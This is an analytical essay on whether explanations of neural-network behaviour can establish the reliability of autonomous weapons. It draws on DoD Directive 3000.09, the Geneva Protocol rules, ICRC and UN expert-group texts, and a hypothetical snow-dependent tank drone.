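# Whether explanations of machine behaviour can establish the reliability of autonomous systems

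## What reliability and explanation mean for an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that acts without a person approving each action. Anyone who deploys one must have evidence to judge beforehand whether it will do what they need. Tests provide some of this evidence, and mathematical proofs and monitoring the system while it runs can provide more. A newer possible source is an explanation of why the system produced a particular output, or of how it produces outputs in general.

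Weapons are the hardest case because their errors kill people, enemies try to cause those errors, and law and military policy set standards that someone has to show the weapon meets.

### Autonomous weapons, old and new

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. The philosopher Nathan Wood notes in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, uses much the same definition.

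That definition does not depend on AI, and many weapons that meet it are decades old. Close-in weapon systems, the fast-firing guns that ships use against incoming missiles, pick out threats mainly by speed and heading. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the radio emissions of radar stations and jammers. Some anti-tank munitions find heavy vehicles by sound, ground vibration or radar. Most of these contain little or no AI, and an engineer can write down the rule each one follows.

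A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. A computer tunes those settings on labelled examples until the function mostly gives the right labels. No engineer writes the rule that separates one kind of picture from another, and the rule is hard to work out from the settings afterwards. Such a system is usually called opaque, meaning that people cannot fully know the internal factors that determine its decisions.

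A hypothetical drone of this kind is built to destroy tanks. A commander marks out an area on a map, and the drone flies there, photographs the ground and passes each picture to a neural network, which returns a score for "tank". The drone attacks if the score is above a certain level. It has flown 300 test runs without an error, all on snow-covered ranges. The network may have learned what a tank looks like, or it may have learned that a large dark shape on white ground is a tank, and the test runs can't show which. The second rule worked on every test range and may have worked in the training photographs too. Engineers call a feature a spurious cue if it goes with the right answer in the training and test data but not in general.

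Under the US directive, this drone is an autonomous weapon system, though the distinction is narrow. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a particular model of tank. The same drone is therefore semi-autonomous when an operator directs it at one column of vehicles, and autonomous when the operator sends it to find any tank of a given model. Giving the operator an abort button does not make the weapon semi-autonomous, because the directive also counts "operator-supervised" weapons as autonomous. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in Just Security, people routinely confuse these categories.

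International forums, however, have no agreed definition of the term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for the US Congress. The closest thing to one is in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), from the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts that debated lethal autonomous weapon systems under a United Nations weapons convention. The text provisionally characterises such a system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. The tank drone would also count under this description.

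The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey then said, in another United Nations transcript, that it takes the report's characterisation as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that a review conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked one, and that talks will continue until 2028.

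People also disagree about what counts as a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor feeds and chooses targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If so, a claim of reliability has to cover that software as well as the drone that delivers the explosive.

### Reliability and its neighbours

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), on AI in national security, defines reliability as the "ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Applying this definition to a system requires specifying what it must do, what counts as failure, and under what conditions it must work.

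A system can perform "as required" only if somebody has stated a requirement. If the drone destroys a friendly tank, it satisfies the requirement "destroy tanks" but fails the requirement "destroy enemy tanks and nothing else".

The Department of Defense counts more than breakdowns as failures. Its list of causes includes human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". If an enemy fools the drone with a plywood tank, the drone has failed, and its makers cannot treat the trick as outside their responsibility. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements (attacks on people or things that nobody meant to attack) to an acceptable level while still meeting the aims of the mission, so a drone cannot meet the standard by never firing.

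The "given conditions", or operating conditions, are the stated range of tasks, places, weather, targets and opponents for which someone claims reliability. A drone's reliability can vary greatly with the mix of conditions it meets. Write *p* for the chance that the drone completes a run without failure in one kind of condition, and *w* for the share of its runs that it flies in that condition. Its reliability over a whole deployment is the sum of *w* × *p* across all the conditions. Suppose *p* is 0.99 over snow and 0.70 over mud. If nine runs in ten are over snow, reliability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70, or about 0.96. If nine in ten are over mud, it drops to about 0.73, even though the drone is unchanged. The 300 test runs are evidence about *p* over snow, but not about *p* over mud unless there is some further reason to think that snow makes no difference.

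Robustness is separate from reliability. The White House defines it as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. A drone that works only over snow could be perfectly reliable for an army that fights only in winter without being robust.

The memorandum leaves accuracy, safety and predictability undefined, and people often use all three as if they meant reliability. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on some set of cases. It can look excellent while reliability is poor. Let the network be right on 99.9 percent of pictures and let each run involve 1,000 pictures. If errors fell independently, the chance of a run with no error would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. (They would not fall independently, since successive pictures of the same field look alike, so the true figure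 could be a good deal higher. The accuracy score alone does not settle it.)

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. A system can be safe without being useful, like a drone locked in a shed, and a drone that reliably meets a careless requirement may be very dangerous. Engineers therefore check both that a system meets its specification (verification) and that the specified system serves its intended use (validation).

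Predictability, unlike the rest, depends on who is predicting. It is the degree to which a given person can foresee what a system will do in a given situation, so the drone may be predictable to its designer but not to its operator.

### Reliable at what, where, and in whose hands

Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that these machines cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and that using them would therefore be unlawful or immoral. In a second article, *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), Wood replies that "reliably" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies a task, an environment and a user.

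Even if a rifle's reliability means only how seldom it jams, no single number can describe it. The rifle jams least in the laboratory, more often in a temperate forest, more again in a tropical forest or a swamp, and most in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can make the figure wrong within an hour. Reliability also depends on the user, since a trained marine clears sand from the breech and takes care to keep it out. Far more people work on an autonomous weapon than on a rifle, and Wood lists a roboticist, a computer scientist, an armaments specialist and a transport crew among those whose skill affects how well it works.

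So far this is hard to dispute, and it agrees with the "given conditions" of the memorandum. The next step is more doubtful. Wood holds that a system must be predictable to be reliable, that predictability varies with the person predicting (a dog's owner can foresee what it will do when a stranger cannot), and that reliability therefore varies with the user too. But a weapon that succeeds in 999 of every 1,000 runs, across all its operating conditions, could well be reliable by the memorandum's definition even if nobody can foresee its failures. Its users can predict the rate of success without being able to predict any particular failure.

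The marine's example also applies only partly to drones. The marine can compensate for the rifle's weakness because everyone knows that sand jams rifles. A drone crew can likewise compensate for weaknesses it knows about, for example by not flying in fog, but not for a dependence on snow that nobody has noticed.

Wood's other main example is the anti-radiation missile, which generally locks on to the strongest radio source in its field of view and attacks it. The missile cannot distinguish a military emitter from a civilian one, so if a careless commander fires it where both are present, it may well destroy the civilian transmitter. Wood denies that this makes the missile unreliable, arguing that it "predictably misbehaves" by doing what its designers built it to do. Wood places the fault with the people who used it in the wrong place.

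Whether that verdict is right depends on the requirement. The missile has performed as required if it has to hit the strongest emitter, but it has failed if it has to hit enemy radars. Under the second requirement, it can be called reliable only if its operating conditions exclude places with civilian transmitters. Either way, commanders can avoid the disaster because they know the rule the missile follows and can work out where it will go wrong, whereas nobody has such a rule for the tank drone.

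### Kinds of explanation

Research on explaining machine behaviour gets much of its visibility from "explainable AI" projects at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US military's research agency. The label covers several quite different products.

Some explanations concern a single decision. An engineer might report that the drone attacked a certain vehicle because of the turret in the middle of the picture. A common form is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to one output, often as a heat map over the photograph. Other explanations concern the whole model, for example, that the network treats any long, dark shape with a barrel as a tank. The difference matters because a claim of reliability is about future runs. An explanation of one past decision is relevant to those runs only if there is reason to think that the network will decide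 other cases in the same way.

Explanations also differ in origin. Designers can build a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. The close-in gun's test of speed and heading comes near to this, and there the rule that engineers read is the rule that the gun follows. With a neural network, engineers usually add the explanation afterwards, by running a second tool that produces an account of what the network did. That account is a separate object from the network, and it can be wrong. Interpretability, the study of how a model's inner workings produce its behaviour, is partly an effort to narrow the gap. (The word also names the degree to which people can understand those workings.)

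Finally, the US Department of Defense directive requires technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel", but those personnel need explanations for different purposes. A designer wants to know why the network errs, in order to repair it. A tester wants to know which conditions to try next. If the tester suspects that the drone relies on snow, for example, the next step is to fly it over mud. An operator may have seconds to decide whether to stop an attack. A commander has to decide whether to send the drone into this valley in this season, and an investigator has to find out what caused a strike that burned a bus. Wood thinks that designers and troubleshooters gain much more from explanations than the people who use the weapon.

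An explanation has to be faithful, whoever its audience is. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually caused the output, and people easily confuse it with plausibility. A heat map that highlights a tank's turret will reassure most people because they would have looked there themselves. But suppose an engineer paints the turret out of the photograph and the network's score barely changes, then darkens the snow around the tank and the score collapses. The heat map was plausible but unfaithful, and an officer who relied on it would trust the drone more without understanding it any better.

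### Sufficient, necessary, or neither

The dispute over explanation and reliability comes down to two questions, and they can have different answers.

An explanation of a system may not be sufficient to show that it is reliable. Even if the drone's engineers had a completely faithful account of its network, that alone might not justify the claim that the drone will perform as required in its operating conditions. Users of the anti-radiation missile, for example, know its rule, but they cannot work out its failure rate from the rule alone, because that rate depends on how often the strongest emitter in view is a civilian one.

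An explanation is necessary only if nobody could justify the same claim without an account of how the network works. Wood observes that opaque systems "may still be highly reliable", and gives the example of combat assault dogs. Nobody can inspect the reasoning of a dog or a soldier, yet armies rely on both. They do so after long training and experience of how dogs and soldiers behave in many kinds of terrain and weather, which is a much stronger basis for reliance than anyone yet has for the drone.

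## What the law of war requires of a weapon's reliability

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), sets no general standard of reliability for weapons. It places duties on people, and a weapon's reliability matters mainly through what those people could foresee when they acquired or used it. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 covers the review of new weapons, Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Article 57 lists the precautions attackers must take. None of these articles sets a maximum failure rate.

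The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

### Reviewing a new weapon

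Article 36 obliges any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer therefore has to foresee how the weapon will behave in service, usually before any commander has used it. Nobody can foresee every use, and William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that reviews normally cover only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. If those circumstances change, the state needs further legal advice.

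The review of the tank drone depends heavily on how the army describes the intended use. If the army specifies "snow-covered ground", the 300 test runs are relevant evidence, and moving the drone to a muddy front in spring would call for more advice. If it specifies "open ground in daylight", a reviewer who relies on those runs has approved the drone for use in mud based on tests in snow. Commanders would then rely on the mistaken approval. Boothby thinks they may assume that the weapons issued to them are lawful, within any limits set by the review or the instructions for use.

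Boothby says testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make the system perform wrongly, including hacking, bias and corrupted software, and must test for every one. They must also assess whether the system reliably notifies its operator when it is not working as designed. Both checks could miss a network's dependence on snow. Testers might not have listed it, and the network would not alert its operator because it would be doing what its training had made it do.

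The ICRC divides an autonomous weapon's performance into parts that a reviewer could examine separately. The target profile (the pattern that triggers an attack) must fit only military objectives, the sensor must detect that pattern accurately, the software and fuse must act on it correctly, and the munition must hit what the system selected. Engineers have long experience of measuring whether munitions hit their targets. The target profile is harder to examine in a neural network, because it isn't written down.

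### Indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks

Article 51(4) prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, attacks that use a weapon which "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", and attacks that use a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. Reviewers have to foresee whether using a weapon will violate these rules in general, and commanders have to foresee whether using it in a particular attack will violate them.

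It is unclear how often a weapon may go wrong before the law treats it as impossible to direct. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* puts the threshold at a "significant degree" of unreliability or unpredictability, which leaves the question open. Courts have not set a figure either. In 2007 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled on rockets that Croatian Serb forces had fired at Zagreb in 1995. Fired from that launch site, the rockets could land about a kilometre off target in any direction. The judges relied on this measurement in finding that the rockets could not hit specific targets in the city, but they did not say whether an error of 500 metres would have been acceptable.

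There is also some disagreement about where a weapon has to work. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature unless its users can comply with the law in "all of the normal or expected circumstances" of its use. The December 2025 negotiating text of the GGE on LAWS, the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, has a narrower prohibition, on systems that are inherently indiscriminate or "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". Suppose an army expects to fly the drone over both empty snowfields and farmland, and the drone cannot tell tanks from tractors on farmland. It would fail the ICRC's test but might well pass the expert group's, because it could be used lawfully over the snowfields. In that case, the law would prohibit only the attacks over farmland.

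The ICRC's reading of the rule on attacks is stricter still, because it depends on what the user knows. In the ICRC's view, sending an autonomous weapon after enemy troop carriers is indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. Activating the weapon "without knowing whether objects other than enemy military vehicles" could trigger them is also indiscriminate. The drone's crew lacks that knowledge on any ground where nobody has tested the drone. If they sent it across a muddy valley full of buses and it attacked only tanks, the attack would still be unlawful on this reading, because they had no grounds to expect that result.

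Taken literally, this would rule out almost everything, since any sensor can be fooled by some object. Elsewhere the ICRC softens it by requiring only that the user be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. The user must understand how the sensors work, how the target profile is defined, how weather or darkness affects them, and how the weapon reacts to errors, tampering and deception. The ICRC compares this to using guided bombs. A commander has to know whether a bomb follows a laser or a satellite signal, because smoke can block a laser and an enemy can fake satellite signals. The commander doesn't need to understand the bomb's circuitry, but does need to know what the bomb is following. The drone's crew does not know this about their drone.

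The ICRC argues, less convincingly, that it is difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of complex swarms (machines that coordinate with one another), because users can predict them only as probability distributions. Gunners also know where shells will land only as a probability distribution, and nobody thinks artillery is unlawful for that reason. The ICRC's objection has force if nobody has measured the distribution in the conditions where the weapon will be used, or if those conditions change too fast for the measurement to stay valid.

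### Precautions before an attack

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. "Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account.

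A commander firing an ordinary missile verifies one target first, but a commander who activates the drone does not know which vehicle it will attack, or exactly when or where. Lawyers disagree about whether the attack begins when someone activates such a weapon or when the weapon selects a target. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, because that is the last moment when a person can make the legal assessment. On this view, the commander has to assess "all possible strikes" in advance, across the whole area and for as long as the drone is active, allowing for foreseeable changes such as refugees filling a road that was empty at dawn. The ICRC thinks that such an assessment is possible only under strict limits on targets and surroundings.

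The duty to choose weapons carefully also depends on what the alternatives are. If the drone wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in every thousand it sees, and an available missile with a human operator would do so once in ten thousand without any military disadvantage, Article 57 supports choosing the missile. If the only alternative is an artillery barrage, it may support choosing the drone. The same error rate could be acceptable in one attack and unacceptable in another, which is one reason why a single maximum error rate would not suit Article 57.

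### The rules that do give numbers

A few arms rules set numerical limits on failure. The Technical Annex to Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement on mines and booby traps to which the United States is a party, covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, and no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If 10 percent fail to self-destruct, the backup can fail in only about 1 percent of those, since 0.1 × 0.01 is 0.001.

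The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off without any further decision by the user. On that view, states have already agreed a numerical reliability rule for an autonomous weapon, though it governs how long the weapon stays dangerous, not whom it kills. A mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, whatever its failure rate. States had to address that problem by other means, such as requiring minefields to be marked and fenced, and in 1997 many agreed to ban anti-personnel mines altogether.

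The other well-known number comes from US policy on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over an area. Bomblets that fail to explode can kill people years later. In 2008 the Department of Defense decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded across the environments where it intended to use them. In November 2017, with too few compliant replacements ready, it dropped the deadline and let commanders keep using the older stocks. It could do this without consulting anyone because the limit was only policy. It still required new purchases either to meet the 1 percent limit or to have features that make unexploded bomblets less dangerous.

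Even a dud rate is hard to measure accurately. Israel's M85 bomblet had a self-destruct mechanism in case it did not explode on landing, and its failure rate in tests was around 1 percent. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, the charity Norwegian People's Aid estimated that about 10 percent of those used there had failed.

### Why there is no such number for misidentification

Dud rates are nevertheless much easier to regulate than mistakes about targets. A tester can fire 10,000 bomblets at a test range and count those that don't explode, and observers will agree on which ones are duds. The rate varies with soil, slope and vegetation, but a bomblet fails in much the same way whether it lands near soldiers or farmers.

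A drone's share of wrongful strikes depends heavily on how many civilians and military targets are nearby. Suppose a drone attacks 95 percent of the tanks it sees and one civilian vehicle in 1,000. In a valley with 40 tanks and 100 civilian vehicles, it would on average strike 38 tanks and 0.1 civilian vehicles, so fewer than one strike in 300 would be wrong. On a highway with 2 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it would on average strike 1.9 tanks and 2 civilian vehicles, so more than half of its strikes would be wrong. A rule capping wrongful strikes at 1 percent of all strikes would allow the drone in the valley but ban it on the highway.

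Regulators could avoid this by capping the error rate per civilian vehicle, here one in 1,000. But that rate depends on the weather, the ground, the kinds of vehicle present and the enemy's behaviour. The enemy gains a great deal by disguising tanks as lorries or placing decoys beside a school, and will look for whatever confuses the network. Trials cannot test the network against tricks the enemy has not yet invented.

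For some targets, there is also no fixed right answer against which to count errors. The ICRC argues that deciding whether something is a military objective calls for judgements that "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". A lorry that carries troops to the front is a lawful target while it does so and may be a civilian object again that evening. The argument is even stronger for people, who can surrender within seconds, but much weaker for tanks, which the law treats as military objectives by nature. Testers could therefore measure how often the drone mistakes other vehicles for tanks in stated conditions. That measurement would be more useful if autonomous weapons were restricted to objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC proposes.

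Governments may also dislike setting a permitted rate of misidentification because it could read like permission to attack a certain number of civilians by mistake. A dud limit is less likely to be read this way because it concerns the unexploded munitions left after an attack. I doubt this objection is decisive in principle, because the law already accepts that commanders make honest errors and permits some expected civilian harm.

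States may yet set numerical reliability standards through national policy, as happened with cluster munitions. Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and suggests they may need to set thresholds for different uses of AI, which reviewers would then apply.

### What states have agreed and proposed

The ICRC (2022) has wanted unpredictable autonomous weapons "expressly ruled out" since 2021. Its 2026 paper words the proposed ban in two ways. The summary would prohibit systems whose functioning and effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained", while the detailed recommendation covers systems whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The choice of word would matter if years of trials on every kind of ground had made the drone's behaviour predictable, but nobody could say why its network chose as it did. On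 the natural reading of "or", the ban would not cover the drone, because people could predict its behaviour. The version with "and" would prohibit it because nobody could explain it, unless explaining its effects is enough without explaining the network.

The December 2025 text from the expert group (the GGE on LAWS) would prohibit the use of a system if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. Under a more weakly worded provision, states "should" ensure that people understand the system's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects through testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations, and through guidance and training for commanders and operators. The text does not contain the words "predictable", "reliable" or "explainable", and none of these measures requires an explanation of why the system selects one target over another.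 The text also recommends "understandable human-machine interfaces", but an interface can be understandable even if the network behind it is not.

Explainability appeared in a later draft, from July 2026. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), one paragraph of that draft required "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" in how these weapons operate. The draft also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and called for testing in realistic and variable environments. The ICRC urged states to keep all these provisions.

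The group adopted its final report that September after late changes. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had brought at the last minute. The chair told the same meeting that the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". Neither speaker mentioned explainability, so their remarks do not show whether the requirement for it survived. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticised the report for not reflecting all the progress made but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

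The November review conference ended without a mandate for those negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which is openly sympathetic to a treaty, describes the last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced the first and the second had been removed. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will decide whether the instrument should be binding only after the expert group has drafted it. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that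 supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Additional Protocol I still sets the main rules for its parties, and it requires foresight but doesn't mention explanation. An army could try to meet that requirement for the drone by testing it over mud, sand and city streets and teaching crews where it fails. Lawyers dispute whether good test results would be enough if nobody could explain them.

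## How defence ministries turn reliability into tests and approvals

*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three checks that an American version of the tank drone would have to pass before troops could use it. A law-of-war review determines whether troops could use the weapon lawfully. A senior review under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 determines whether it meets the department's policy on autonomy. Test and evaluation establishes what the weapon can do and where its limits lie. All three draw on the same evidence, and once a weapon exists, much of that evidence comes from tests.

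### Three checks on one drone

The Department of Defense exempts supervised autonomous weapons from the senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, which should cover the close-in guns on warships. It also exempts weapons that have only semi-autonomous modes. The tank drone needs the review because it searches for tanks to attack and isn't defending anything. Adding a semi-autonomous mode would not exempt it, because it would still have an autonomous one.

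Three senior officials must approve the drone before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. No finished weapon exists at the first review, so the officials work mainly from designs and plans.

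| What officials verify | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, the training and the doctrine let them exercise it |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
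| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability under realistic conditions | Tests assess reliability under realistic conditions |
| Correction | No requirement | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

Before the drone is fielded, the officials must verify that tests assess its reliability. The directive does not set a required result, so the officials decide whether the measured reliability is good enough.

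The officials' approval covers the weapon as its developers described it. The drone needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside that approval. As with the legal review, the wording of the description matters a great deal. If the officials approved the drone for "open ground", the army could probably send it to a muddy front without a new review.

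The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, so in principle a drone rushed to the front would still need both. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to report any such waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

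### What the tests have to show

Under the directive, testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

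The drone's 300 flawless runs over snow would not meet this standard. If the army plans to fight on other terrain, the runs did not take place in a realistic environment. An adaptive adversary also changes its behaviour after seeing what the weapon does. To imitate one, a test team would have to hide tanks under nets, paint them white and set out plywood decoys, then drop the tricks that failed and develop the ones that worked. The directive limits this to "realistic and practicable" countermeasures, so testers need not prepare for an enemy with unlimited means, but they still have to guess what a real enemy would think of.

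The amount of testing needed depends on the harm a mistake could do. The plans that officials examine before development must establish reliability to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". A drone that could kill a bus full of people therefore needs stronger evidence than one that could disable an empty radar station. The directive does not specify a failure rate or a number of trials, but it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, so its drafters evidently thought such figures were worth seeking.

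Whether an engagement counts as unintended depends on what commanders or operators meant to hit. The definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. When a gunner fires a guided missile at one lorry, the intended target is clear. A commander who activates the drone intends something like "enemy tanks in this valley", which leaves unclear whether to include a burnt-out tank, a tank whose crew is surrendering, or a captured tank that friendly troops are driving. Someone has to settle such cases in writing before the testers can count the drone's mistakes.

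Testing continues after the first operational trials. Any later change to the weapon must go through "appropriate" testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers must also look for new operating states, and they may have to retest the whole system if the way the weapon moves between states changes. These rules suit a machine with distinct modes, such as search, track and attack, because engineers can list the modes and the permitted moves between them. The rules are less suited to a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour without changing those modes or moves. For example, if engineers retrain the drone on photographs of muddy fields, it may attack different vehicles.

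The Congressional Research Service reads the directive broadly, giving machine learning as an example of a change that would send a weapon back for testing. That is the safer reading, but it leaves open how much testing is "appropriate" after each round of retraining, which matters a good deal if the weapon is retrained every week.

### Explainability as a separate requirement

The directive also requires a weapon's technology and data to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". It includes this requirement in a list of design features, alongside cybersecurity and protection against tampering, rather than in the passage on testing. It does not present the requirement as a way of achieving "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work.

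Neither senior review has an explicit check on explainability. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the drone's design and controls are "readily understandable to trained operators", but this need not cover the network's choice of targets. The closest check is that the weapon is consistent with the Pentagon's five AI principles of 2020. One of these, "traceable", requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Another, "reliable", requires well-defined uses and testing within those uses throughout the system's life.

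"Explainable by relevant personnel" most naturally means that staff can explain the technology and its data, not necessarily that anyone can explain each attack. The drone's makers might satisfy it with good records of how they built the network and where the training photographs came from. Such records would be a modest but useful explanation. If they showed that every photograph of a tank came from winter exercises, a tester would have reason to suspect that the network relied on snow to recognise tanks, and to fly the drone over mud. The records would not show that the network had actually learned to rely on snow.

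NATO's 2021 AI strategy also separates reliability from explainability. Its reliability principle closely follows the American one, calling for well-defined uses and for testing and assurance throughout a system's life. Its principle of "explainability and traceability" calls for AI that people can appropriately understand, and it includes verification and validation among the ways to achieve this. A state could therefore meet part of the explainability principle by testing.

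Britain's Ministry of Defence calls the corresponding principle "understanding". Its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies five principles that the ministry published in 2022. One requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The understanding principle requires the relevant people to understand systems and their outputs well enough for their roles. The ministry accepted in 2022 that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully, and in such cases it called for an audit of either the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies the people accountable for the system. Engineers could audit the drone's outputs without explaining how the network reached them, by storing every picture with the network's score and having experts check the decisions afterwards.

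None of these lists of principles settles whether excellent test results can make up for a poor explanation, or the reverse. A reviewer therefore has to decide without guidance when a drone is strong on one and weak on the other.

### A new memorandum and an overdue update

President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Its policy has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, national security agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" by design, and must test, evaluate, validate and verify it.

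The memorandum does not mention explainability. Of its four qualities, the closest is steerability, which the memorandum defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. But engineers can shape behaviour that they cannot explain. If further training stops the drone from attacking tractors, they have steered it, even if nobody can tell what changed inside the network. Controllability, the ability to monitor a system and correct it, does not require an explanation either.

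Two former officials each approved of something in the memorandum when they assessed it for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, previously the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, called the assurance standard precise but added that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. He also noted that the new policy moves testing of the most advanced models into the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract. Under the Biden administration, this testing was voluntary and went through a civilian standards body. Michael Horowitz, who once directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, saw "more continuity than change" in the policy. His main doubt was whether people would trust this White House to carry it out.

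The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. Such methods would help because two manufacturers' failure rates are hard to compare if only one tested against decoys. The methods go to the White House for review and will be published only "where appropriate", so the public may never see them. The memorandum also proposes a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money.

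It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still based their argument on the existing review and described revising it as one of the remedies under debate. Even if the Pentagon does not publish a change to the directive, a 2023 law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days and explain the reasons.

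The January 2023 text therefore still applies. It was a light revision of the 2012 original. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official article from the time, reported that the core remained the same. The memorandum now requires a review every year.

Before the deadline passed, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent the Pentagon a letter questioning whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asking how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an accident, so that an allied country would restrict American access to its bases or airspace. On this argument, the consequences of an unintended engagement go well beyond the people it kills, so a test standard that scales with consequences should be higher than the direct damage alone would suggest.

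### The Coons-Reed bill

Three days after Trump signed the memorandum, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill to put much of the existing review into law. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) repeats many of the directive's phrases, including the requirement that test plans match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. It also sorts weapons into two levels, according to whether a failure would pose little or no risk to human life or a moderate to high risk. The drone would belong in the higher level, but the bill does not attach a separate test standard to either level.

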